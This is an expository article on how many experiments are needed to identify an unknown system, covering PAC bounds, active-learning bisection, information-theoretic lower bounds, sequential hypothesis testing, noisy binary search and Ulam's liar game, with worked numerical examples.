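# How Many Experiments Are Needed to Identify an Unknown System: The Theoretical Bounds

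## Experiments, hypotheses and what it means to identify a system

Query complexity is the number of experiments needed to learn an unknown system well enough for some purpose. It matters when experiments take time or money, as when a chemist looks for the temperature at which a reaction starts, a laboratory screens thousands of blood samples for a rare infection, or a company pays people to label photographs. Researchers in learning theory, information theory, statistics and control theory have all studied it, mostly using different terms. For many kinds of system, they have proved how many experiments any method must use and how much an experimenter gains by choosing each experiment based on earlier outcomes. The gain is sometimes exponential and sometimes close to zero, and much of the theory is about distinguishing these cases.

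In this theory, a system is a fixed but unknown rule that turns an input into an outcome. An experiment, or query, tests one input and returns one outcome. Most of the results concern systems with only two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, which could stand for "no reaction" and "reaction". Learning theorists call the outcome of such a system a label. The rule may involve chance, in which case repeating an experiment can give a different outcome.

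The experimenter also needs a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules that they consider possible. If this class contains every function from inputs to labels, the outcomes at tested inputs don't constrain the outcomes at untested ones, because every way of labeling the untested inputs matches some candidate that also fits the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a theorem to this effect in *Understanding Machine Learning*. On an infinite set of inputs, for any learning method and any number of random examples, there is a system on which the method has at least a 1-in-7 chance of ending with an error rate of 1/8 or more.

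VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules on a line that switch once from 0 to 1 have VC dimension 1, because no such rule gives 1 at the left of two points and 0 at the right. Rules that give 1 inside an interval and 0 outside have VC dimension 2, because none of them produces 1, 0, 1 on three points. A class can be learned from random examples if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

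### What counts as success

The strictest goal is to identify the exact hypothesis, which makes sense when the class is finite. If the candidates form a continuum, such as every temperature between 20 and 100 degrees, a finite number of yes-or-no outcomes generally cannot single one out. The sensible goal is then to find a hypothesis that disagrees with the system on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, measured under a probability distribution that represents the cases that will matter later.

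When examples are drawn at random, a learner may be unlucky and draw the same uninformative input repeatedly, so the theory also allows a failure probability $\delta$. A method that gets within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Leslie Valiant introduced this framework in 1984.

Often the experimenter needs less than this. A farmer who compares ten fertilisers wants the best one and doesn't need a precise figure for the worst. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023), a dissertation on learners that choose their own data, treats "best action identification" as a goal separate from prediction. It has two versions: the experimenter either fixes the confidence and tries to use few experiments, or fixes the number of experiments and tries to make a wrong choice unlikely. The number of experiments needed can differ enormously between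 these goals for the same system, so a claim that fifty experiments are enough means little unless it specifies the goal.

### Who chooses the input, and when

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, describe three kinds of access, from the weakest learner to the strongest. In passive learning, the learner receives random inputs with their labels. In pool-based learning, it has a pool of unlabelled inputs and chooses which labels to request. With membership queries, it can construct any input and request its label, even if the data contain nothing similar.

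Pool-based access suits the common case where inputs are easy to collect but labelling them takes a lot of work. Zhu's example is ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million images that 48,940 annotators in 167 countries took more than two years to label.

An adaptive experimenter waits for each outcome before choosing the next experiment, while a non-adaptive one fixes all the experiments in advance, as an agronomist must when every plot has to be sown in the same spring. An experimenter can also work in between, in rounds, running a batch of experiments in parallel each time. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) uses the number of rounds to measure how adaptive a method is.

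### A threshold between 0 and 1

Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and let the system return 0 below some unknown threshold $t$ and 1 at or above $t$. The hypothesis class contains one rule for every possible $t$. A guess $\hat t$ has error $|\hat t - t|$, because the guessed and true rules disagree only between the two thresholds.

Start with a passive learner that returns any threshold consistent with its examples. Zhang (2019), in *CSC 665*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof of how many examples this takes. Mark off a stretch of width $\epsilon$ just to the left of $t$ and another just to the right. If at least one example lands in each, every consistent threshold lies within $\epsilon$ of $t$. A single example misses a given stretch with probability $1-\epsilon$, so $m$ independent examples all miss it with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon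 m}$. There are two stretches, so the chance of failure is at most $2e^{-\epsilon m}$, which falls to $\delta$ when

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 3,689 examples. About 1,500 are enough for a learner that returns the midpoint between the highest example labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1.

No passive learner can do much better than that. If two thresholds are slightly more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no answer is within $\epsilon$ of both. Unless an example lands between them, the labels are the same whichever threshold is true, and the learner fails on at least one of the two with probability at least one half. All $m$ examples miss the gap with probability about $(1-2\epsilon)^m$, so the failure probability on the worse threshold is at least half of this. Reducing this lower bound to 0.05 takes about 1,150 examples.

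A learner that can choose its inputs starts by testing 0.5. If the outcome is 1, the threshold is at 0.5 or below; if it is 0, the threshold is above 0.5. Half of the candidates remain, and the learner next tests the middle of that half. The set of hypotheses consistent with every outcome so far is called the version space, and here it is always an interval. After $k$ experiments the interval has width $2^{-k}$. Since $2^{-10}$ is 1/1024, ten experiments are enough for $\epsilon = 0.001$, or nine if the learner answers with the midpoint of the last interval. A learner that cannot choose its inputs needs roughly 1,000 experiments for the same error. For an error of one in a million, the numbers are roughly 20 with choice and 1,000,000 without.

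The learner can get this saving without composing its own inputs. Dasgupta points out in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that a pool of random unlabelled points is enough. When the points are sorted along the line, their hidden labels are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, and binary search finds the switch. With a pool of 3,689 points, this takes 12 labels.

If the learner may choose any inputs but must fix them all in advance, its $n$ tests cut the line into $n+1$ pieces. At least one piece has width $1/(n+1)$ or more, and an answer inside it can be off by half its width. An evenly spaced grid is the best design, and it needs 499 tests for $\epsilon = 0.001$, a half to a third as many as random examples require. The rest of the saving comes from adaptivity, which means choosing each test after seeing the outcomes of earlier ones.

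Entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is, helps explain why. An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, nine-to-one odds have 0.47 bits, and a certainty has 0. If all thresholds were equally likely at the start, every test in the bisection is an even chance and so provides 1 bit. A passive learner that has narrowed the threshold down to an interval of width 0.01 can already deduce the label of 99 out of every 100 further examples, so those labels give it no information.

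Halving the candidates with each test is possible only if some test splits them evenly. *Lecture 17*, notes from a University of Washington course, contrasts thresholds with a "needle in a haystack", a class in which each rule gives 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. With 1,000 such rules, a test that returns 0 rules out only one candidate, so no strategy is better than trying the inputs one at a time.

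Theorists state such results in order notation, which drops constant factors. $O(f)$ means at most a constant times $f$, $\Omega(f)$ means at least a constant times $f$, and $\Theta(f)$ means both. In the threshold problem, passive learning needs $\Theta(1/\epsilon)$ examples and bisection needs $\Theta(\log(1/\epsilon))$ experiments. The notation does not distinguish 1,150 labels from 3,689, although the difference matters to anyone paying for them.

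### When no hypothesis fits perfectly

All of this assumes the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in the class fits the system perfectly and outcomes have no noise. One wrong outcome is enough to make plain bisection fail, because the learner discards the half that contains the true hypothesis and never reconsiders it.

With noisy outcomes a single experiment rarely rules a hypothesis out. It shifts the odds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how fast: it is the average evidence, per outcome drawn from a distribution $P$, in favour of $P$ over a rival $Q$,

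$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

On average, each toss of a fair coin gives 0.029 bits of evidence against the theory that it lands heads 60% of the time, so the odds in favour of the fair coin double about every 34 tosses.

An agnostic guarantee does not assume that any hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. The learner must come within $\epsilon$ of the best hypothesis in the class, however poor that hypothesis is. This guarantee is weaker but requires more samples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the passive sample complexity as growing like $1/\epsilon$ in the realizable case, up to a logarithmic factor, and like $1/\epsilon^2$ in the agnostic case. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the agnostic case requires about a thousand times as many samples.

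"Misspecified" describes the system, not the guarantee, and means that the true rule lies outside the class. Even the best hypothesis in the class then has some error, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the approximation error, and no number of experiments reduces it. Adaptive methods may also fail to find that best hypothesis. Suppose the experimenter believes in a threshold, but the system returns 1 only between 0.3 and 0.6. Bisection tests 0.5 and gets 1, tests 0.25 and gets 0, tests 0.375 and gets 1, and closes in on 0.3. Every outcome agrees with a threshold at 0.3. That rule is wrong on all inputs above 0.6, so its error is 0.4, while the rule "always 0", which is also in the class (up to a single point), has an error of only 0.3. More bisection will not reveal the mistake, because it never tests above 0.5 again. A passive learner would probably find a contradiction within about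 ten examples. Bisection needs few experiments because it skips inputs whose outcomes the class already determines, but those are the inputs that would show that the class is wrong.

### What a lower bound covers

Proving an upper bound requires only one method and a count of its experiments, but a lower bound must hold for every possible method. The argument with two nearby thresholds proves such a bound for passive learning without assuming anything about how the learner works. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the learner sees the same labels under both thresholds. For adaptive yes-or-no experiments, a counting argument shows that at least nine are needed at $\epsilon = 0.001$, so bisection with a midpoint answer, which uses nine, is optimal.

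The number can change only if the assumptions change. If an instrument returned both the distance and the direction to the threshold, one experiment would be enough. If earlier knowledge had already placed the threshold between 0.40 and 0.41, three would be enough. A claim to have beaten a lower bound therefore implies that some assumption behind it does not hold, and it is fair to ask whether that assumption concerns the class, the kind of access, the kind of outcome or the noise.

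Most of the bounds in this field are worst-case, or minimax. Wang and Dughmi define sample complexity as the smallest number of experiments at which the best method exceeds the error tolerance with probability at most $\delta$, given the worst system in the class and the worst distribution of inputs. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) uses the same idea for the number of labels a learner must request. A minimax lower bound guarantees only that every method needs that many experiments for some system in the class, so most systems may need fewer.

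Learning an interval illustrates the gap. Suppose the system returns 1 inside an unknown interval, and the learner tests random points until one returns 1, then bisects to find each end. Dasgupta uses essentially this scheme to show how much the number of tests depends on the target. For an interval of width 0.25 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the learner needs about four tests to find a point inside and about ten for each end, or about 24 in all. For an interval barely wider than 0.001, finding the first point inside takes about 1,000 tests, and no search method can improve on the order of $1/\epsilon$ for the worst of these narrow targets. An average-case bound weights each target by its probability. If both ends fall at random between 0 and 1, narrow intervals are rare and the average is a few dozen experiments, but this figure depends on the assumed distribution of the ends.

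An instance-dependent bound gives the number of experiments needed for the particular system at hand, here as a function of the interval's width. Without further conditions, a lower bound of this kind would be zero, because a learner that always answers "0.37" is correct without running any experiments when the threshold is 0.37. Theorists therefore restrict the bound to methods that would also succeed on the other systems in the class.

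## The minimum set by information

The number of hypotheses in the class is enough to set a minimum on the number of experiments. Suppose each experiment has at most $r$ possible outcomes, without noise, and the experimenter runs $T$ of them. An adaptive strategy is then a tree. The first experiment is at the root, each outcome leads along its own branch to the next experiment, and every path ends in an answer. With $T$ levels and $r$ branches at each fork, the tree has at most $r^T$ end points. If the class $H$ contains more hypotheses than that, two of them share an end point, and the experimenter gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. Certain identification therefore requires $r^T \ge |H|$, or

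$$T \ge \frac{\log |H|}{\log r}.$$

This is the counting bound. It also covers non-adaptive strategies, whose trees have the same experiment at every fork of a level. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) applies the bound to finding a few infected blood samples by testing mixtures of samples. If 2 of 1,000 samples are infected, there are 499,500 possible pairs, so no method can be sure of identifying the infected pair with fewer than 19 yes-or-no tests.

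Allowing some chance of failure barely lowers the minimum. A strategy with $T$ yes-or-no experiments has at most $2^T$ end points, each with one hypothesis as its answer, so it can be right for at most $2^T$ hypotheses. If all $|H|$ hypotheses are equally likely, it succeeds with probability at most $2^T/|H|$. For 1,000 hypotheses, ten experiments may be enough for certainty, but nine succeed at most 51.2% of the time and five at most 3.2%.

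The same argument shows why the threshold problem needs nine experiments at $\epsilon = 0.001$. Each answer is accurate enough for an interval of thresholds 0.002 wide, so covering the range from 0 to 1 takes 500 different answers, and eight experiments can lead to only 256.

When some hypotheses are more likely than others, the worst case stays the same but the average can fall well below it. A yes-or-no experiment reduces uncertainty by at most 1 bit on average, and identifying the system requires reducing it to zero, so the average number of experiments is at least the entropy of the prior, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. For example, if one hypothesis has probability 0.9 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy is 1.47 bits. An experimenter who can test any group of hypotheses can test the most likely one first and, if it is false, repeatedly halve the set of those remaining.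 This takes 2.0 experiments on average and 11 at worst.

### Noisy outcomes and Fano's inequality

With noise, one hypothesis can lead to many different end points, and counting them no longer works. Information theorists use Fano's inequality instead. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it through the uncertainty that remains after the experimenter has answered. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely hypotheses and the answer is wrong with probability $\delta$. Whether the answer is right is worth at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding the true hypothesis takes at most another $\log_2 M$ bits, but this happens only a fraction $\delta$ of the time. The remaining uncertainty is at most $1 + \delta\log_2 M$ bits, so the experiments must have supplied the rest. If no experiment can yield more than $C$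 bits, then

$$T \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 M - 1}{C}.$$

The capacity $C$ is 1 for a reliable yes-or-no outcome and $1-h(p)$ for one that is wrong with probability $p$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. For 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is 9 experiments without noise, 16 if one outcome in ten is wrong, and 292 if four in ten are wrong.

This bound also holds when experiments are chosen adaptively. The experimenter picks each experiment based on earlier outcomes, so only the new outcome, not the choice, adds information about the system. Scarlett and Cevher use this to show that the total information is at most the sum of what the individual experiments yield, whether or not the design is adaptive. Adaptivity can still bring each experiment closer to its capacity, as bisection does for thresholds.

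Without noise, Fano's inequality gives a looser bound than counting. With five experiments and 1,000 hypotheses, it limits the chance of identifying the correct one to 60%, while the true limit is 3.2%.

If the outcome is a number, one experiment can yield far more than one bit. *Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements* (Mazumdar and Sangwan, 2025) considers a list of components, each present or absent, and an instrument that returns a weighted sum over those present. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of the sum show which components are present, so one noiseless measurement is enough for a list of any length. This doesn't violate the counting bound, because the instrument must have $2^n$ distinguishable readings for $n$ components.

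Noise removes most of this advantage. With Gaussian noise, a measurement yields at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+S)$ bits, where $S$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Finding 10 components among 1,000 requires 78 bits. That takes at least about 156 measurements with $S=1$, 45 with $S=10$, and still 16 with $S=1{,}000$, because the information per measurement grows only with the logarithm of $S$.

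### Telling two close hypotheses apart

For two hypotheses, the counting bound is one yes-or-no experiment. If the hypotheses predict nearly the same outcomes and the outcomes are noisy, distinguishing them can take thousands of experiments, and proving this requires a different argument.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, starts from the identity that the expected evidence for the true hypothesis over its rival equals the sum, over all kinds of experiment, of the expected number of runs times the experiment's KL divergence. The identity holds even when experiments are chosen adaptively, because the experimenter would make the same choice after the same outcomes whichever hypothesis was true. If $\mathrm{KL}$ is the largest divergence of any available experiment, the expected evidence is at most $\mathrm{KL}$ times the expected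 number of experiments.

The final verdict depends only on the outcomes, so it can't contain more evidence than they do. A verdict that is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ under either hypothesis is itself worth at least $(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. Putting the two together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \frac{(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

which is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/\mathrm{KL}$ when $\delta$ is small. The divergence here is in natural logarithms, which makes it 0.69 times its value in bits.

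If the hypotheses predict averages that differ by $D$, in Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the KL divergence is $D^2/2s^2$, so the number of experiments needed is of order $(s^2/D^2)\log(1/\delta)$. For example, suppose a fertiliser either has no effect or raises the yield of a plot by a tenth of the standard deviation between plots. At $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is 530 plots on average. It rises much more for a smaller effect than for greater confidence. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million raises it about fivefold, to about 2,760, while an effect ten times smaller, with $\delta$ still at 0.05, raises it a hundredfold, to 53,000.

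Wald's sequential test comes close to the 530. It updates the odds after every outcome and stops once they are decisive enough. An experimenter who must fix the number of plots in advance needs 1,083, about twice as many, and the ratio approaches four as $\delta$ gets very small. So when there is only one kind of experiment, the only adaptive choice is when to stop, which reduces the number of experiments by a constant factor. The general-purpose bounds for a fixed number of experiments are rather loose here. The standard Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 322, and an inequality of Le Cam's, which Balsubramani derives in the same framework, gives 665.

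Many problems have both a large class and close rivals. Scarlett and Cevher study a network of two-state switches in which linked pairs tend to agree and the links form no loops. Each sample shows the state of every switch, and the task is to find the links. For 1,000 switches and a 5% failure probability, counting the possible networks gives a minimum of only 10 samples, because each sample may carry up to 1,000 bits. But if linked switches agree just 55% of the time, a network with one link produces almost the same samples as a network with none, and the bound rises to about 1,180. For large networks, their lower bound on the total number of switch readings does not fall if the experimenter can choose which switches to read after seeing earlier samples.

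### Chernoff's sequential design

With several rivals, it may be that no single experiment separates the true hypothesis from all of them. Chernoff (1959), in *Sequential Design of Experiments*, proposed a rule for this case, which statisticians still use as a benchmark. At each step the experimenter finds the hypothesis $i$ that fits the outcomes so far best and acts as if it were true. The next experiment is a random draw from the mixture $q$ of available experiments that makes the weakest comparison as strong as possible:

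$$D^*(i) = \max_q \min_{j \ne i} \sum_e q(e)\,\mathrm{KL}_e(i\,\|\,j),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_e(i\,\|\,j)$ is the divergence between what hypotheses $i$ and $j$ predict for experiment $e$. In the version in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012), the experimenter stops when the leading hypothesis makes the data at least $1/c$ times as probable as its nearest rival does, where $c$ is the price of an experiment relative to that of a mistake.

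A small example shows why mixing experiments helps. Suppose hypothesis A leads, with rivals B and C. One experiment gives 0.5 units of evidence per run against B and none against C, and another gives 0.25 against C and none against B. Running only one experiment would never rule out both rivals. If a third of the runs go to the first experiment and two thirds to the second, evidence against each rival grows by an average of 1/6 of a unit per run. For $\delta = 0.001$, ruling out both takes about $6.9 \times 6 \approx 41$ experiments, or 14 of the first and 28 of the second after rounding up.

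As $\delta$ goes to zero, the expected number of experiments under this rule approaches $\ln(1/\delta)/D^*(i)$. Chernoff later wrote in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973) that the rule is optimal in the sense that a procedure that does better on one hypothesis must do worse by an order of magnitude on some other. His original proof covered finitely many hypotheses, and *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended it to infinitely many.

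To use the rule, the experimenter must know the distribution of outcomes for every experiment under every hypothesis, as *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) points out. Chernoff also assumed that every experiment helps distinguish every pair of hypotheses. Later versions drop this assumption by occasionally running an experiment at random, so that an early mistake can't keep the experimenter choosing only tests that would never reveal it.

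A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies to very small $\delta$ and a fixed number of hypotheses. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, object that this ignores the experiments needed to narrow down a large class. One of their methods starts with experiments that separate all pairs of hypotheses and switches to Chernoff's rule only once one hypothesis is fairly probable. Chernoff conceded that his rule relies as much on an estimate from a few observations as on one from many. He cites simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which the task was to find the one odd coin in a group or to match three populations to their known averages. At error rates of about 5%, his rule did worse than a method by Box and Hill that picks experiments using an approximation to the expected drop in entropy.

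### Twelve coins and thirteen coins

The counting bound is exact when every experiment can split the remaining hypotheses evenly among its outcomes. When the available experiments can't do that, the number needed can exceed the bound by a little or a lot.

In a classic puzzle, one of 12 coins is heavier or lighter than the rest, and the solver must use a balance to find it and determine which it is. There are 24 possible cases. Three weighings, with three outcomes each, have 27 possible results, so the counting bound allows a solution.

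The solver weighs coins 1–4 against 5–8, and each possible outcome leaves 8 cases. If the pans balance, the odd coin is among 9–12. The solver then weighs 9, 10 and 11 against three good coins. If the pans balance again, coin 12 is odd, and weighing it against a good coin shows whether it is heavy or light. If the pans tip, the direction shows whether the odd coin is heavy or light, and weighing 9 against 10 identifies it.

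If coins 1–4 go down in the first weighing, either one of them is heavy or one of 5–8 is light. The solver then weighs 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6. If the left pan goes down, coin 1 or 2 is heavy or coin 6 is light, and weighing 1 against 2 shows which. If the right pan goes down, coin 3 or 4 is heavy or coin 5 is light, and weighing 3 against 4 shows which. If the pans balance, coin 7 or 8 is light, and weighing one against the other finds it. If 5–8 go down instead, the same procedure works with the two groups swapped.

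With 13 coins there are 26 cases, fewer than the 27 possible outcomes of three weighings, but three weighings are not enough. Suppose the first weighing puts $k$ coins on each pan. (Unequal numbers are useless, because the pan with more coins goes down regardless.) If the pans tip to either side, $2k$ cases remain, and if they balance, $2(13-2k)$ remain. Two more weighings can separate at most 9 cases, and both of these numbers are even, so each outcome of the first weighing can leave at most 8. Its three outcomes can therefore cover at most 24 cases, fewer than the 26 required.

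An extra coin known to be good removes the obstacle. The solver can then start by weighing five of the 13 coins against four others plus the good coin, which leaves 9 cases if the pans tip and 8 if they balance. Two more weighings are enough for either. If the solver only has to name the odd coin, without saying whether it is heavy or light, three weighings are enough for 13 coins even without the extra coin.

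### The needle in a haystack

In the needle class, where each of $N$ hypotheses gives 1 only at its own input, the counting bound is too low by an exponential factor. Each 0 eliminates only one hypothesis, so the worst case takes $N-1$ tests. For $N = 1{,}000$, the worst case is 999 tests, although only about 10 bits are needed to identify the hypothesis. If all hypotheses are equally likely, the average is about 500 tests.

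The first test is almost certain to return 0, so it yields only 0.011 bits. An experimenter who stops after $T$ tests and guesses is right with probability $(T+1)/N$. After ten tests this probability is 1.1%, whereas ten even splits would have identified the system with certainty. A string of 0s gives no hint about where to look next, so adaptivity helps only by letting the experimenter stop on finding the needle.

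The difficulty comes from the limited set of experiments available. If one experiment could test any group of inputs and show whether the needle is among them, ten would be enough, and the experimenter could choose all ten in advance. The experimenter would number the inputs in binary and use each experiment to test the inputs that have a 1 in one particular digit. The ten outcomes would give the binary digits of the needle's number.

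The number of experiments needed depends just as much on the goal. The 999 tests are necessary only for finding the one input where the output is not 0. The rule "always 0" is wrong at only that one input in 1,000, so an experimenter who just wants to predict outcomes with an error of at most 0.001 needs no experiments.

With noise, it also takes far more experiments to confirm that there is no needle than to confirm that there is one. *Testing for Anomalies* (2020) considers a system with many components, at most one of them faulty, where each experiment probes a single component. If nothing is faulty, a probe of one component gives no evidence about a fault in any other, so Chernoff's mixture must spread the probes over all of them, and $D^*$ is the divergence of a single probe divided by the number of components. With 1,000 components, 0.5 units of evidence per probe and $\delta = 0.001$,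 ruling out a fault takes about 13,800 probes. If one component is faulty and the experimenter already suspects it, each probe of it gives evidence against both "no fault" and a fault anywhere else. When the divergence in that direction is also 0.5, about 14 probes are enough.

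## Answers that are sometimes wrong

Plain bisection cannot recover from a false answer. The number of experiments a more robust search needs depends on how the errors arise. They may be random, like instrument noise, or an adversary may place them where they most hinder the search.

Suppose a target sits at an unknown position in a sorted list of $n$ positions, and each question asks whether it lies before some point in the list. With random errors, each answer is false with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each answer then carries at most $I(p) = 1-h(p)$ bits, so by Fano's inequality a reliable search needs about $\log_2 n / I(p)$ questions. For $n = 2^{20}$, about a million positions, that is 20 questions at $p=0$, 38 at $p=0.1$ and about 2,800 at $p=0.45$.

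### Repeating questions or reweighting positions

The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Bisection has $\log_2 n$ steps and one wrong majority ruins the search, so each step may fail with probability at most about $\delta/\log_2 n$. Each step therefore needs a number of repetitions proportional to $\log(\log n/\delta)$, and the total grows like $\log n \cdot \log(\log n/\delta)$, a factor of $\log\log n$ more than necessary. With a million positions, $p=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$, each of the 20 steps needs 15 repetitions, or 300 questions in all.

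Repeating a question is wasteful because each repetition yields less information. At $p=0.1$, the first answer to an even split yields 0.53 bits. Asking again yields 0.21 bits on average, and if the two answers agree, a third yields only 0.03 bits.

Michael Horstein described a better method in 1963, for sending messages over a noisy line. The experimenter keeps a probability for every position, all equal at first, and always asks about the median, the point with half the probability on each side. After each answer, they multiply the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by $2(1-p)$ and those on the other side by $2p$. They stop when one position has probability at least $1-\delta$.

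This method recovers from mistakes without any special procedure. Suppose the positions run from 0 to 1, the target is at 0.7, $p=0.1$, and the first answer falsely puts the target below 0.5. The upper half then has probability 0.1, and the next question is at 0.28. The true answer is "above", which multiplies the upper half's probability by 1.8. After three true answers in a row, that probability is 0.58 and the next question is at 0.57, which is in the correct half.

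The same multipliers determine how fast the search goes. At $p=0.1$, a true answer raises the logarithm of the target's probability by 0.85 bits and a false one lowers it by 2.32 bits, so the average gain is $0.9\times0.85-0.1\times2.32=0.53$ bits, which equals $I(p)$. The target starts with probability $2^{-20}$, so the logarithm must rise by 20 bits, which takes about 38 questions.

In a real list the median usually falls inside a single position, so no question splits the probability exactly in half. Burnashev and Zigangirov dealt with this in 1974 by choosing at random between the two nearest questions. They proved that the expected number of questions is at most

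$$\frac{\log_2 n + \log_2(1/\delta) + \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}{I(p)},$$

or about 62 in the example with $\delta=0.001$. Ben-Or and Hassidim published essentially the same algorithm in 2008, but Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found flaws in their proof. The more serious one is easy to make with adaptive experiments. Ben-Or and Hassidim picked out the questions asked in one stretch of the list and treated the errors among them as independent coin tosses. Each error is indeed independent, but earlier answers determine where later questions fall, so a group of questions selected by position is not a fair sample. Dereniowski and colleagues gave a corrected proof, and also a method whose worst case, not only its average, has $\log_2 n/I(p)$ as its leading term.

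Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, settled how the average depends on confidence. The best possible expected number of questions is

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

up to a factor that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The factor $1-\delta$ is there because an experimenter who may fail with probability $\delta$ can give up at the outset almost that often and ask nothing. In the second term, the denominator is the KL divergence between the answers to a question whose truth is "yes" and one whose truth is "no". The 2 appears because the experimenter has to rule out an error on either side, with one comparison just before the suspected position and another just after it.

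| Chance of a false answer | $\log_2 n/I(p)$ for $n=2^{20}$ | Confidence term, $\delta=0.001$ | Confidence term, $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 168 | 41 | 82 |
| 0.45 | 2,768 | 688 | 1,377 |

At $p=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$ the total is about 46 questions, fewer than Burnashev and Zigangirov's 62. But their figure is guaranteed for this list, while the 46 omits terms that are negligible only for very long lists.

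It matters whether errors are independent. If an instrument always gives the same wrong answer to the same question, repeating the question is useless. Gu and Xu mention a version of sorting in which each pair of items can be compared only once, and no algorithm can reliably get the whole order right. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) covers a milder case, where earlier errors may make the next one predictable. Its algorithm uses chains of verifying questions and backtracks when they fail, but the proof has to bound the probability of whole sequences of errors instead of treating each check separately.

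### When questions near the target are the hardest

A fixed error rate is often unrealistic. Toxicologists, for example, look for the dose that kills half of a population, and close to that dose each animal's outcome is nearly a fair coin toss. In 2007, Karp and Kleinberg modelled this as a row of $n$ coins whose unknown chances of heads increase along the row. The goal is to find a place where the chance is within $\varepsilon$ of a target $\tau$. They showed that order $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ tosses are necessary and sufficient at a fixed failure probability, so the $\log\log n$ factor can be avoided here too.

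The constants in Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms were too large for practical use. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better one would beat simple repetition only when $n$ has trillions of digits. They propose running Horstein's method as if every coin's chance of heads were exactly $\tau-\varepsilon$ or $\tau+\varepsilon$. Many coins may be closer to $\tau$ than that, in which case no single position accumulates enough probability to be selected, but the search spends much of its time at acceptable positions. Gretta and Price prove that after slightly more than $(\log_2 n)/C$ tosses, where $C$ is the capacity of a toss, a guaranteed fraction of the visited positions are acceptable. A short second search among a sample of the visited positions then finds an acceptable one. The capacity is roughly $\varepsilon^2/(2\tau(1-\tau)\ln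 2)$, so for $\tau=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million coins, the leading term is about 690 tosses.

In their simulations, the new method beat repetition for rows of more than about 1,000 coins, and at a billion coins it used 2.3 times fewer tosses. This gain is modest for a method that removes a factor that grows with $n$, partly because 28% of the tosses went to the second search, which is negligible in theory. The method also gains little when the coins are easier to tell apart than $\varepsilon$ requires. Finding a version that gains more in that case, with good constants, remains an open problem.

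In *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler scheme in which the two "halves" overlap, so candidates near the cut survive either answer. Increasing the overlap makes errors less likely but lengthens the search.

### Searching against a liar

Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and a million if the person answering may lie once. The questioner may ask whether the number is in any chosen set and must end up certain of the number. Alfréd Rényi had independently proposed a similar game.

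The lower bound is the counting bound, adjusted for lies. Fix a strategy with $q$ questions. The secret number and the position of the lie, if there is one, determine the whole sequence of answers. Each number can therefore produce $q+1$ different sequences, one without a lie and one for each question that the responder might lie about. No two numbers may share a sequence, so $n(q+1)\le 2^q$. With 24 questions a million numbers would need 25 million sequences, but there are fewer than 17 million. With 25 questions they need 26 million out of 33.6 million. At least 25 questions are therefore necessary. Spencer (2003), in *LIAR!*, gives the general form of this "volume bound" for up to $k$ lies,

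$$n\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{q}{i}\le 2^q,$$

which requires at least 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three.

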